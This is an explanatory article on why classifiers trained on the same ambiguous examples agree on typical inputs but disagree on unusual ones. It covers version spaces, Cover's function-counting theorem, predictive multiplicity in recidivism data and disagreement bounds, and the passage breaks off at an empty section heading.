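# Ambiguous training data: why classifiers fitted to the same examples agree on typical cases and disagree on unusual ones

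## What it means for training data to be ambiguous

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Developers usually don't write the sorting rule themselves. They collect examples, have people label them, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The training data are ambiguous when different rules fit the labelled examples equally well, which happens quite often. Two classifiers that learned from the same ambiguous data can agree on nearly every ordinary input and still give opposite answers on an unusual one.

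A rule here is the whole function from inputs to labels, including the labels it gives to inputs nobody has tried yet. The training set is the examples that the algorithm learns from. Developers usually keep back a second batch, the held-out set, and the share of it that the classifier labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. Both sets normally come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear in them with the same frequency. An input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution. If inputs are pictured as points on a map, the decision boundary is the line where the classifier's answer changes from one class to the other. Since the examples alone may not single out a rule, the result also depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning algorithm to one rule that fits the examples rather than another, such as a tendency towards simple rules.

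### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and all the labels are correct. Each picture has two yes-or-no features, whether the animal is a cow and whether the ground is grass. These features allow four kinds of picture, but the training set contains only two, since it has no cows on sand and no camels on grass.

A rule gives one of two labels to each of the four kinds, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The training set determines the labels for two kinds and leaves the other two open, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit it. The other twelve mislabel at least one of the kinds in the training set.

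| Fitting rule | Answers "cow" when | Cow on grass (in training) | Camel on sand (in training) | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | the animal is a cow | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background | the ground is grass | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Both | the animal is a cow and the ground is grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| Either | the animal is a cow or the ground is grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |

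Adding ten thousand more photographs of cows on grass would not remove any row from this table. One correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand removes "background" and "both", and one of a camel on grass then removes "either". Each of these photographs is a disambiguating example, meaning that rules which fit the training data give it different labels, so its true label eliminates some of them.

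*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows beside the labels that a commercial image tagger gave them. The tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one of the two cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other the most specific animal label was "mammal". The paper's experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest instead. A network trained to recognise coyotes, bobcats and other local animals mislabelled 19% of new pictures from familiar camera locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the error to 8% and 20%, so it was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

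Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues added camels to the example a year later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses cows and camels in what it explicitly calls a thought experiment, to motivate a training method. Some later work reports the thought experiment as a result. For instance, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell camels from cows. The measurements Beery and colleagues made are real evidence that a change of scene hurts classifiers. They are weaker evidence of ambiguity, because a network may fail in a new place for several reasons, and testing a single network cannot show whether another, equally accurate at the old locations, would have done better.

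A similar, older story has even less evidence behind it. In this story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and the network sorted every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

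This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that disagree about whose tanks they were and which pictures were sunny, and traces the tale to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. But Leask, Armstrong and Gorman deliberately re-enacted it in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune (further train) an existing image model. The classifier separated its training pictures perfectly, but it no longer did so cleanly on similar pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness. They show rankings of 30 pictures and give no accuracy figures, so the re-enactment shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

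### Grue, and the red pixel

The underlying puzzle also arises without computers. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked why green emeralds count as evidence that all emeralds are green. In the definition that Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024) give in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is "grue" if someone examined it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examined it before *t* and it is blue. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour at *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

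Goodman answered the obvious objection, that "grue" is artificial because its definition includes a date, by pointing out that this depends on which words are taken as basic. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which also includes the date. Neither vocabulary is better on logical or grammatical grounds. Goodman concluded that people generalise with "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, and words that pick out the same things, in far more past predictions. In machine learning terms, entrenchment is an inductive bias. It comes from the learner's history and could not be learned from the emeralds.

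*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a modern version of the puzzle. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using training pictures whose top-left pixel happens to be red every time. It is then shown a picture whose top-left pixel is yellow. The rule "cat or dog" fits the training set, but so does "cat or dog, with the two answers swapped if the pixel is yellow". Logicians write the second rule as *x* XOR *y*, where *x* is the animal and *y* is the pixel colour, which determines whether *x* is flipped. The two rules agree on every training picture and give opposite answers on every picture with a yellow pixel. As with the cows, the training set covers only two of the four combinations of animal and pixel colour, so four rules fit it. Of the other two rules, one answers "cat" for every picture with a yellow pixel and the other answers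 "dog".

The grass varies with the label, so a classifier could use the background alone and get every training picture right. The red pixel never varies, so it predicts nothing on its own, but it still makes the data ambiguous. Checking a training set for misleading correlations would reveal the problem with the grass but not the one with the pixel.

Nobody expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel, which is why Aaronson and colleagues chose the example. The swapped rule fits the data just as well and is nearly as easy for a network to represent, so networks must avoid it because the learning algorithm favours other rules by default. A learner built so that the swapped rule was more natural to express than plain "cat or dog" would choose the swap when given the same pictures. Aaronson and colleagues propose, with supporting theorems, that learners should by default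 favour rules that depend on few features.

### Noisy labels and misleading features

Two other defects of training data can produce similar failures, and the remedies are different.

Training data can be ambiguous even when every label is correct, as in the cow example. The intended rule fits the training set perfectly, but so do other rules. Label noise means that some labels are wrong, as when an annotator marks a camel as a cow, so the intended rule no longer fits perfectly. More examples of the same kinds will correct for noise if the mistakes are random, but they will not resolve ambiguity.

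The other defect is that a misleading feature sometimes predicts the label better than the proper one does, so the most accurate rule is not the intended one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photograph did not show, the ink carries information that the image of the lesion lacks, and a classifier must use it to reach the best possible accuracy on such pictures. But there would be no ink yet in the clinic, where the classifier is supposed to help make the judgement.

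Arjovsky and colleagues built training data in which an image's colour predicts its label better than the digit does. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave label 0 to the digits from 0 to 4 and label 1 to the rest. Then they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured the images red or green, making the colour match the label 80% of the time in one training batch and 90% in another. A network that minimised its errors on the two batches scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on a test where the colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on the same noisy labels with the colour removed scored about 73% in both training and testing, so the noise did not directly cause the drop. It contributed by making the digit a less accurate guide to the label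 than colour.

Those scores are averages over ten training runs, and the test score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the ten networks failed alike. D'Amour and colleagues expect this of a conflict, since identically trained classifiers that have all learned the same wrong rule should share its defects. They contrast it with underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many classifiers with equal held-out accuracy and different behaviour elsewhere. In that case, even changing the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights) can change the classifier's behaviour in deployment. Differences between runs therefore show that more than one rule was available, but agreement doesn't show that only one was, because a learner with a strong inductive bias might learn "background" every time.

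In the cow example, the label always matches the animal, so the background adds no information once the animal is known. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. By that definition the grass would not count as spurious, although a classifier could still rely on it completely. D'Amour and colleagues also use the word "shortcut" for the ambiguous case, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone which problem an author means.

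Many data sets will fall between the clean cases. In the original thought experiment only *most* cows stand on grass, and a few cows on sand are enough to stop "background" from fitting perfectly. In practice, a learner may still use the background. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) recreates the thought experiment with artificial data that contains all four combinations of animal and background, and makes the animal signal a hundred times weaker than the background signal. A learner can reach zero error from the animal alone, but only with large weights, so a method that evaluates rules by their training error may accept one that uses the background.

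### Two kinds of edge case

A classifier that fails "at the edges" may be failing on borderline cases or on uncovered cases. A borderline case is an input close to the line between two classes, such as a blurred shape on the horizon that might be a cow or a camel. An uncovered case is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training, such as a new combination of familiar features. One example is a cow on a beach in good light, though people would recognize it easily. Both differ from typical cases, which are the kinds of input that were common in training.

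Each picture can be scored from −1 to 1 on how cow-like the animal is, *a*, and how grassy the ground is, *g*. Cows on grass are near (1, 1) and camels on sand are near (−1, −1). The rule "animal" has its decision boundary at *a* = 0, and the rule "background" has its boundary at *g* = 0. If each classifier uses distance from its boundary as its confidence, both will have low confidence on a murky picture at (0.1, 0.1). The cow on the beach, at (1, −1), is at distance 1 from each boundary, the same as a typical cow on grass, so both classifiers will be as confident about it as about an ordinary picture, but they will give opposite answers.

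A third rule, "cow if *a* + *g* is above zero", also fits the training set. Its boundary passes through (1, −1), so the beach cow is borderline for this classifier as well as uncovered by the training set. Raising the threshold slightly turns the rule into "both", and lowering it slightly turns it into "either". Whether an input is borderline depends on the rule, but whether it is uncovered depends on the training set, so a classifier's uncertainty is a guide only to whether an input is borderline.

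Labelling more borderline pictures therefore does little to reduce ambiguity. A hundred careful labels on murky shapes, each slightly cow-like on slightly grassy ground or slightly camel-like on slightly sandy ground, will determine where along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) the answer should change. They don't determine whether the line there should run across *a*, across *g*, or at a slant between them.

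## How many rules fit the same examples

Only four rules fit the cow and camel pictures because that example had two features. The number grows quickly with more features, and it also depends on which rules the learner can represent.

### The version space

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the usual name for the fitting rules in the 1970s. The *version space* is the set of rules that a learner can represent and that give every training example its correct label. If *H* stands for all the rules the learner can represent, and the training examples are inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then the version space is

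*V* = { *h* in *H* such that *h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* }

The *region of disagreement* contains every input on which at least two rules in *V* give different labels. For the cow pictures, it consists of cows on sand and camels on grass. Every input in the region is a disambiguating example.

If *H* contains every possible function, the region of disagreement is as large as it can be. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 1,024 possible inputs and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that sort them into two classes. A hundred different labelled examples leave 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit. For each of the other 924 inputs, exactly half of those rules give the label "cow" and half give "camel", so a learner that can represent every rule and has no bias toward any of them can only guess.

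### Cover's count for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are a much smaller set of rules. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive and "camel" if it is negative. One of the features can be a constant 1, whose weight then acts as a threshold. The weights have infinitely many settings, but most small changes to them do not alter any label, so it makes more sense to count labellings, meaning the different ways to assign two labels to a given set of *N* inputs. There are 2ᴺ of these. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, worked out how many of them a linear classifier with *d* weights can produce:

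C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × the sum of (*N*−1 choose *k*) for *k* from 0 to *d*−1

Here (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that every group of *d* or fewer points is linearly independent. With three weights, for instance, no three points may lie in one plane through the origin.

Two weights can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a clock face. Only the arrow's direction affects the labels. Each example corresponds to a line through the centre, and arrows on one side of the line label that example "cow" while arrows on the other side label it "camel". Three examples give three lines, which cut the clock face into six slices, and all the arrows within a slice give the same three labels. The formula gives the same count, C(3, 2) = 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, out of 8 conceivable labellings. Once the examples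 have labels, the version space is a single slice. With more weights, planes cut up a higher-dimensional space in the same way. Cover and Efron note that Jakob Steiner proved this theorem for two and three dimensions in 1826 and that Ludwig Schläfli later extended it to any number of dimensions.

Cover then considered a new, unlabeled point. The point is ambiguous if rules in the version space give it different labels. The probability that it is ambiguous can be derived in four steps.

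1. Suppose some fitting weights label the new point "cow" and others label it "camel". Move gradually from the "cow" weights to the "camel" weights by mixing the two in changing proportions. Every mixture still labels all the training examples correctly, because a mixture of two positive sums is positive and a mixture of two negative sums is negative. The sum for the new point starts positive and ends negative, so for some mixture it is exactly zero, and the decision boundary passes through the new point.
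2. The reverse also holds. If some fitting weights put the boundary exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge will move the point to either side without changing any training label. So the new point is ambiguous exactly when a fitting boundary can pass through it.
3. Forcing the boundary through the new point takes away one degree of freedom. What remains is the choice that a linear classifier with *d*−1 weights would have, and such a classifier can produce C(*N*, *d*−1) labellings of the training inputs.
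4. Of the C(*N*, *d*) labellings available, C(*N*, *d*−1) therefore leave the new point ambiguous. If the training labels are one of the available labellings, picked at random with equal chances, the probability that the new point is ambiguous is C(*N*, *d*−1) / C(*N*, *d*).

Each labelling of *N* points extends to *N*+1 points in one way if the new point is unambiguous and in two ways if it is ambiguous. So C(*N*+1, *d*) = C(*N*, *d*) + C(*N*, *d*−1), where the last term is the number of labellings that leave the new point ambiguous. Applying this recurrence repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives Cover's formula.

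For a classifier with ten weights the numbers are as follows:

- With 10 examples, the classifier can produce all 1,024 labellings, and 1,022 of them leave a new point ambiguous. The probability is about 0.998.
- With 20 examples, it can produce 524,288 labellings, exactly half of the 1,048,576 that exist, and 339,532 of them leave a new point ambiguous. The probability is about 0.65.
- With 40 examples, it can produce about 586 million labellings, only one in 1,900 of those that exist, and about 162 million leave a new point ambiguous. The probability is about 0.28.

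For larger classifiers, the probability depends almost entirely on the number of examples per weight, *N*/*d*. As *d* grows with *N*/*d* held fixed, the probability tends to 1 if *N*/*d* is at most 2, and to 1/(*N*/*d* − 1) if *N*/*d* is greater than 2.

| Examples per weight | 10 weights | 100 weights | Limit for very many weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.887 | 1 |
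| 4 | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

Two examples per weight is also the point at which a linear classifier can produce exactly half of all labellings. When there are many weights, this fraction drops abruptly around that point. By the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a classifier with 100 weights can produce nearly every labelling of 150 points but fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 250 points. The probability that a new point is ambiguous falls much more slowly, reaching 1% at about 101 examples per weight.

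### Data with few real dimensions

Many modern classifiers have more weights than training examples. They often do well on new examples, even though Cover's formula, applied naively, makes every new point ambiguous for them. One possible reason is that real data do not fill the whole space. The pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, for example, so photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of all pixel patterns. Such points are usually not in general position, so Cover's count does not apply to them.

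In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend the count to such data. They split the set of possible inputs into components, each with its own span (the smallest flat space through the origin that contains it). The dimension of the span then largely replaces *d* in Cover's formula. Suppose a classifier has ten weights, but all 20 training examples come from a component that spans only three dimensions. For a new point from the same component, the probability of ambiguity is C(20, 2) / C(20, 3) = 40/382, or about 0.10, compared with 0.65 under Cover's original formula.

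For a new point from a component outside the span of the training data, the probability is 1, however many examples there are. Part of the new point lies in a direction in which no training example extends. The weight for that direction is multiplied by zero in every training example, so the learner can set it to any value without changing a training label, and a large enough value decides the label of the new point.

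The cow on the beach is a simple example. If pictures are scored on cow-likeness and grassiness, as before, and the two scores are always equal in training, then every training picture lies on a line, the diagonal of the map. The beach cow, at (1, −1), lies off that line. Similarly, the red pixel never changed colour in training, so a picture where it has a different colour lies outside the lower-dimensional space that contains the training pictures.

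Häberle and Bölcskei also revise the threshold of two examples per weight. They define capacity as the largest number of examples for which a linear classifier can produce at least half of the labellings, for almost any choice of examples from the data. This capacity equals twice the smallest span among the components. If inputs have 1,000 features but each input uses only ten of them, the capacity is 20 instead of 2,000. Curvature raises capacity by increasing the span. A one-dimensional curve that winds through three-dimensional space has a span of three, so curved data allow more ambiguity than flat data of the same dimension.

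These results assume that the training data do not vary at all in the missing directions, but real photographs would scatter a little around the diagonal. Suppose 10,000 of them lie close to its two ends, cows near (1, 1) and camels near (−1, −1). The beach cow is still ambiguous, because "animal" and "background" both separate the two groups perfectly. But the photographs now span the whole map, and for two weights Cover's formula gives a probability of only 1/*N*, or one in 10,000, that the beach cow is ambiguous. The formula averages over 20,000 labellings, most of which nobody would use, and only the real labelling and its copy with every label swapped leave the beach cow ambiguous. We can therefore learn very little about the labels people actually give from an average over random labellings.

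### Rules that fit almost as well

In practice, an exact version space is often empty because the labels are noisy or the features don't fully determine the answer. The natural replacement is the set of rules that do nearly as well as the best one.

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of different rules that fit the same examples equally well the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He was mainly concerned with explanation. If several models predict equally well but rely on different variables, a researcher cannot tell from any one of them how the data were produced.

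Researchers define the set in slightly different ways. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the ε-optimal set, which contains every rule whose average error on the data distribution is at most some small number ε. This set can contain infinitely many rules, so the paper also groups together rules that give the same answers on a chosen batch of unlabelled inputs. With two classes and *n* such inputs, there are at most 2ⁿ groups. Cover also counted labellings instead of weights, but here the batch can come from a different distribution than the training data.

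Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline classifier, the one with the lowest training error, and take every rule whose training error is at most ε higher. Their term *predictive multiplicity* means that some rule in this set contradicts the baseline on at least one training example. They measure it in two ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of training examples that at least one rule in the set labels differently from the baseline.
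- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of training examples on which any single rule in the set differs from the baseline.

Ambiguity in this sense is a percentage for a particular data set and a particular ε, and is narrower than the ambiguity of training data in general. The paper illustrates both measures with 100 points that have two yes-or-no features, 25 points for each combination. The correct label is "+" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all of this right, and four of them tie for best:

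| Features | Correct label | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | − | − | − | − | + |
| second only | + | + | + | − | + |
| first only | + | + | − | + | + |
| both | − | + | − | − | − |

Each rule gets one row wrong, which is 25 points out of 100. Any two rules differ on two rows, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever rule is the baseline, at least one other rule disagrees with it on every row, so the ambiguity is 100% and every point's label depends on which of the four equally accurate rules is chosen.

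Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can never exceed ε plus twice the baseline's error. When two rules disagree about a case with two possible classes, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two rules' combined errors. In the table the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, and the four rules reach it. This limit doesn't apply to ambiguity, because different rules can contradict the baseline on different people. If the baseline fits the data perfectly and ε is zero, the limit on discrepancy is zero, so any conflict between the rules lies outside the training set.

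### Measurements on real data

Marx and colleagues applied these measures to eight data sets on recidivism (reoffending) from three American sources, predicting outcomes such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. For each data set, they used software that searches exhaustively for the best solution to find the linear classifier with the lowest training error, which served as the baseline. To measure ambiguity, they took each person in the training data and found the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction. If its error was within ε of the baseline's, the person counted as ambiguous. To measure discrepancy, they searched the near-optimal set for the rule that agreed least with the baseline.

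Allowing one percentage point of extra error, they found that between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the data set. One data set was the news organisation ProPublica's records on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. For predicting any rearrest in those records, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

Cover's formula assumes that a linear classifier can fit the labels exactly, but the best one for this data set was wrong on 32.7% of the training examples. The data set has 5,380 people and 18 features, so even after Marx and colleagues set aside a fifth of the people for testing, there were more than 200 examples per weight. If the labels could be fitted exactly, fewer than one new point in 200 would be ambiguous. Because the best classifier makes so many errors, many other rules could do about as well while being wrong about different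 people.

Marx and colleagues describe one person whom the baseline classifier predicted would be rearrested. A second linear classifier with the same training error (32.7%) and test error (33.4%) predicted no rearrest for that person. A third, about one percentage point less accurate, also predicted no rearrest, and its predictions differed from the baseline's for 16.8% of all people in the training data and 15.1% of held-out people. Marx and colleagues also compared the near-optimal classifiers by their gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups. This did not single out one classifier either, because 102 of them were within one percentage point of the smallest gap.

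Conflicting predictions can also fall unevenly on different groups. When competing models predicted violent rearrest from the ProPublica records, 72.9% of African Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measures to classifiers that output a risk instead of a yes or no, so that competing models give each person a range of possible risks. It reports a different pattern for rearrest, with an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The two papers predict different outcomes with different kinds of classifier, so their figures don't contradict each other, but neither pattern is a fixed property of the groups.

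The 2022 paper also includes tests on medical and lending data. Among three of its data sets, the rearrest data had the highest discrepancy and the sleep apnoea data had the highest ambiguity, so a high value of one measure does not imply a high value of the other. The results also changed considerably with the definition of "nearly as good". Models with near-optimal training loss are a different set from models that are near-optimal at ranking people by risk, and ambiguity and discrepancy differ between the two sets. A figure such as 44% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure of performance, the tolerance ε and the class of models used to compute it.

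A more powerful class of models, such as neural networks, could raise or lower these figures. A larger class contains more rules, which tends to raise the count. But its best rule may also make fewer errors, which lowers the limit on discrepancy and can exclude rules that were near-optimal in the smaller class.

### Which of the fitting rules a learner would return

These numbers describe which rules exist, but not how likely a real training method is to return each one. Marx and colleagues repeated their measurement on the ProPublica rearrest data by fitting 1,100 linear classifiers with logistic regression, using different strengths of two standard penalties on the weights. Among the near-optimal classifiers this produced, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the exhaustive search. Logistic regression never found most of the conflicting rules, partly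 because it minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors, and a rule that makes few errors can still score badly on that substitute.

Whether the larger or smaller figure matters depends on the question. Marx and colleagues care about people who might want to contest a decision. For that purpose, it is enough that an equally accurate rule would have decided otherwise, even if no standard software would have produced it. To predict how much a classifier's answers will change when a company retrains it, one needs the probability of each rule, not just a count. One could also sample rules according to how plausible they are given the data, as Bayesian methods do, and count the conflicts in the sample. Marx and colleagues consider this useful but warn that it can understate the problem because a sample will miss some competing rules.

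Another limitation is that ambiguity and discrepancy, as Marx and colleagues define them, only cover conflicts on the training examples, which include many borderline people but no uncovered cases. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use this limitation to separate predictive multiplicity from underspecification, which for them concerns conflicts on out-of-distribution data. They propose to measure the *degree of underspecification* as the fraction of a model class's volume taken up by its largest subset in which every model has low training and validation error and any two models label nearly all out-of-distribution inputs differently.

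A ratio of volumes is closer to a probability than a count is, because it is roughly the chance that weights picked at random would land in the subset, although real training does not pick weights at random. Teney and colleagues state their definition for two classes and require the models in the subset to disagree with one another on nearly every input. With two classes, if two models both contradict a third on nearly every input, they must agree with each other on nearly every input. Read literally, the definition therefore never allows more than two models in the subset, even when many rules fit the data. In practice, Teney and colleagues instead train several models together, push them to rely on different features, and count how many they can obtain that still fit the data. This number depends on the training method as well as on the examples.

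## Why a held-out test cannot tell the rules apart

Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. In the cow example, this cannot distinguish the four rules that fit the training data, because the held-out pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. They show only cows on grass and camels on sand, so all four rules score 100%. Real data sets often contain a few unusual cases, which may or may not be enough to tell the rules apart.

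### How far accuracy forces agreement

The limit on discrepancy that Marx and colleagues proved is a special case of a more general bound. If one classifier mislabels a share *a* of typical cases and another mislabels a share *b*, they disagree on at most a share *a* + *b*, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate on typical cases can therefore disagree on at most 2% of them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this bound and calls the disagreement rate *churn*.

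The bound is only an upper limit, because accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two classifiers disagree. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy may disagree on 10% of typical cases, if they never err on the same case, or on none, if they make exactly the same mistakes. For example, a training algorithm with no random choices returns the same classifier every time it is run on the same data, however inaccurate that classifier is.

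Discrepancy compares each near-optimal rule with the baseline. Any two rules whose error rates are within ε of the baseline's rate *e* can disagree with each other on at most a fraction 2*e* + 2ε of examples. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves such limits geometrically, by treating each classifier's answers as a list of 0s and 1s and its error rate as the distance from the list of true labels.

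These bounds apply to each distribution separately, using the error rates on that distribution. In the cow example, "animal" and "background" both have an error rate of zero on typical pictures, so they cannot disagree there. On pictures of cows on beaches, "animal" is always right and "background" is always wrong, so the two rules always disagree, which matches the upper limit of 0% + 100%. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on independent samples from one distribution will approximately agree on most inputs. Even a complete answer would not establish what those models do on inputs from a different distribution.

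A few unusual pictures in the held-out set may not help much either. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a cow on sand. A classifier that relies on the background gets all of these wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If its accuracy is about 98% and the held-out set has 10,000 pictures, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points from chance alone, which is larger than the loss. A developer who checked the ten or so beach cows separately would notice the problem immediately, but might not think to check them.

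### Two correlated features

How often "animal" and "background" disagree depends on how closely the two features go together. Let *a* again be a picture's cow-likeness and *g* its grassiness, but now suppose that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation *r* is 1 if they are always equal and 0 if they are unrelated. "Animal" gives the label "cow" when *a* is positive, and "background" does so when *g* is positive. Their disagreement rate is

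arccos(*r*) / π

where arccos(*r*) is the angle whose cosine is *r*. The formula follows in four steps.

1. Write *g* = *r* × *a* + √(1 − *r*²) × *z*, where *z* is a standard normal variable independent of *a*. This gives *g* the right spread and the right correlation with *a*.
2. Plot every picture at the point (*a*, *z*). Since *a* and *z* are independent and equally spread out, the cloud of points looks the same in every direction from the centre.
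3. The decision boundary of "animal" is the line *a* = 0, and that of "background" is the line where *r* × *a* + √(1 − *r*²) × *z* = 0. Both pass through the centre, and the angle between them is arccos(*r*).
4. The rules disagree in the two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge takes up arccos(*r*) of the full angle 2π, so together they contain a share arccos(*r*)/π of the pictures.

| Correlation *r* | Disagreement rate |
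|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 66.7% |

Suppose *r* is 0.999 in training and the correct label is "cow" when *a* + *g* is positive, so it depends equally on both features. Each rule then mislabels 0.7% of pictures, for a held-out accuracy of 99.3%, and the two rules disagree on 1.4%, the most that the *a* + *b* bound allows. If the classifiers are used on pictures where *r* is 0, each is right only 75% of the time and they disagree on half of all pictures, even though the rules and the distribution of each feature by itself are the same as before.

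The kind of disagreement also depends on *r*. At *r* = 0.999 the wedges are so narrow that nearly all the disagreements are borderline cases. The cow-likeness score is within 0.18 of zero in all but about one in 60,000 of them. At *r* = 0, both scores are more than one standard deviation from zero in a tenth of the disagreements, so both classifiers would be confident and still give opposite answers.

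### How many examples would separate the rules

Training examples can sometimes rule out every rule but the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a theorem about when this happens. Suppose one of *M* candidate rules is correct and the labels contain no mistakes. The *disagreement set* of two rules is the set of inputs they label differently. Let α be the smallest probability of any pair's disagreement set under the training distribution.

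The chance that *n* independent examples all miss a particular disagreement set is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all the pairs gives a limit on the probability that the examples miss at least one set:

*M*(*M* − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ

This limit counts each of the *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs twice, so it is looser than it needs to be. If the examples include an input from every disagreement set, each wrong rule mislabels at least one example. Only the correct rule then fits them all, so a learner that returns a fitting rule will be right on every input, even out of distribution.

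In the cow example, suppose that one training picture in 1,000 shows a cow on sand and one in 1,000 shows a camel on grass, so α = 0.001. With four rules and 10,000 examples, the chance that more than one rule survives is at most 12 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 1,800. The exact chance is about one in 11,000, because one picture of each unusual kind is enough to rule out all but one rule. With 1,000 examples, the exact chance is 60%.

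If the training set contains no cows on sand and no camels on grass, α is 0 and no number of examples will separate the rules. The formula then gives 12 for every *n*, which places no limit on a probability.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of examples needed to bring the limit below 1%. When α = 0.001, four rules require about 7,100 examples and a thousand rules require about 18,400, because *n* grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. With four rules and an α of one in a million, *n* rises to about 7.1 million. A disagreement set that training examples rarely fall in is therefore a much greater obstacle than a long list of candidate rules.

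The theorem requires a finite list of rules. With infinitely many, some rules may disagree only on arbitrarily rare inputs. One example in the paper has a rule that labels every input "no" and, for each input, another rule that labels only that input "yes". If "no" is always correct, no finite set of examples can eliminate all the other rules. A learner that tries "no to everything" first will still be right from the start because of its inductive bias, even though the data never exclude all the alternatives.

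Variety in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. A classifier that learns to mark sums as right or wrong might be trained only on sums in which no digit is carried, such as 12 + 34. There are infinitely many such sums, and a rule that adds each column and ignores carrying fits them all. But that rule marks 17 + 25 = 42 as wrong.

Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can always arise when there are infinitely many inputs, two labels and at least three candidate rules. With only two labels, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training examples come only from those inputs, the data are the same whichever of the two rules is correct, so the learner has to return the same classifier. Wherever the two rules differ, that classifier is wrong under one of them. The paper concludes that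 any guarantee of good performance on other inputs must depend on how the training inputs relate to those inputs, as well as on the set of rules.

### The ratio between training and test probabilities

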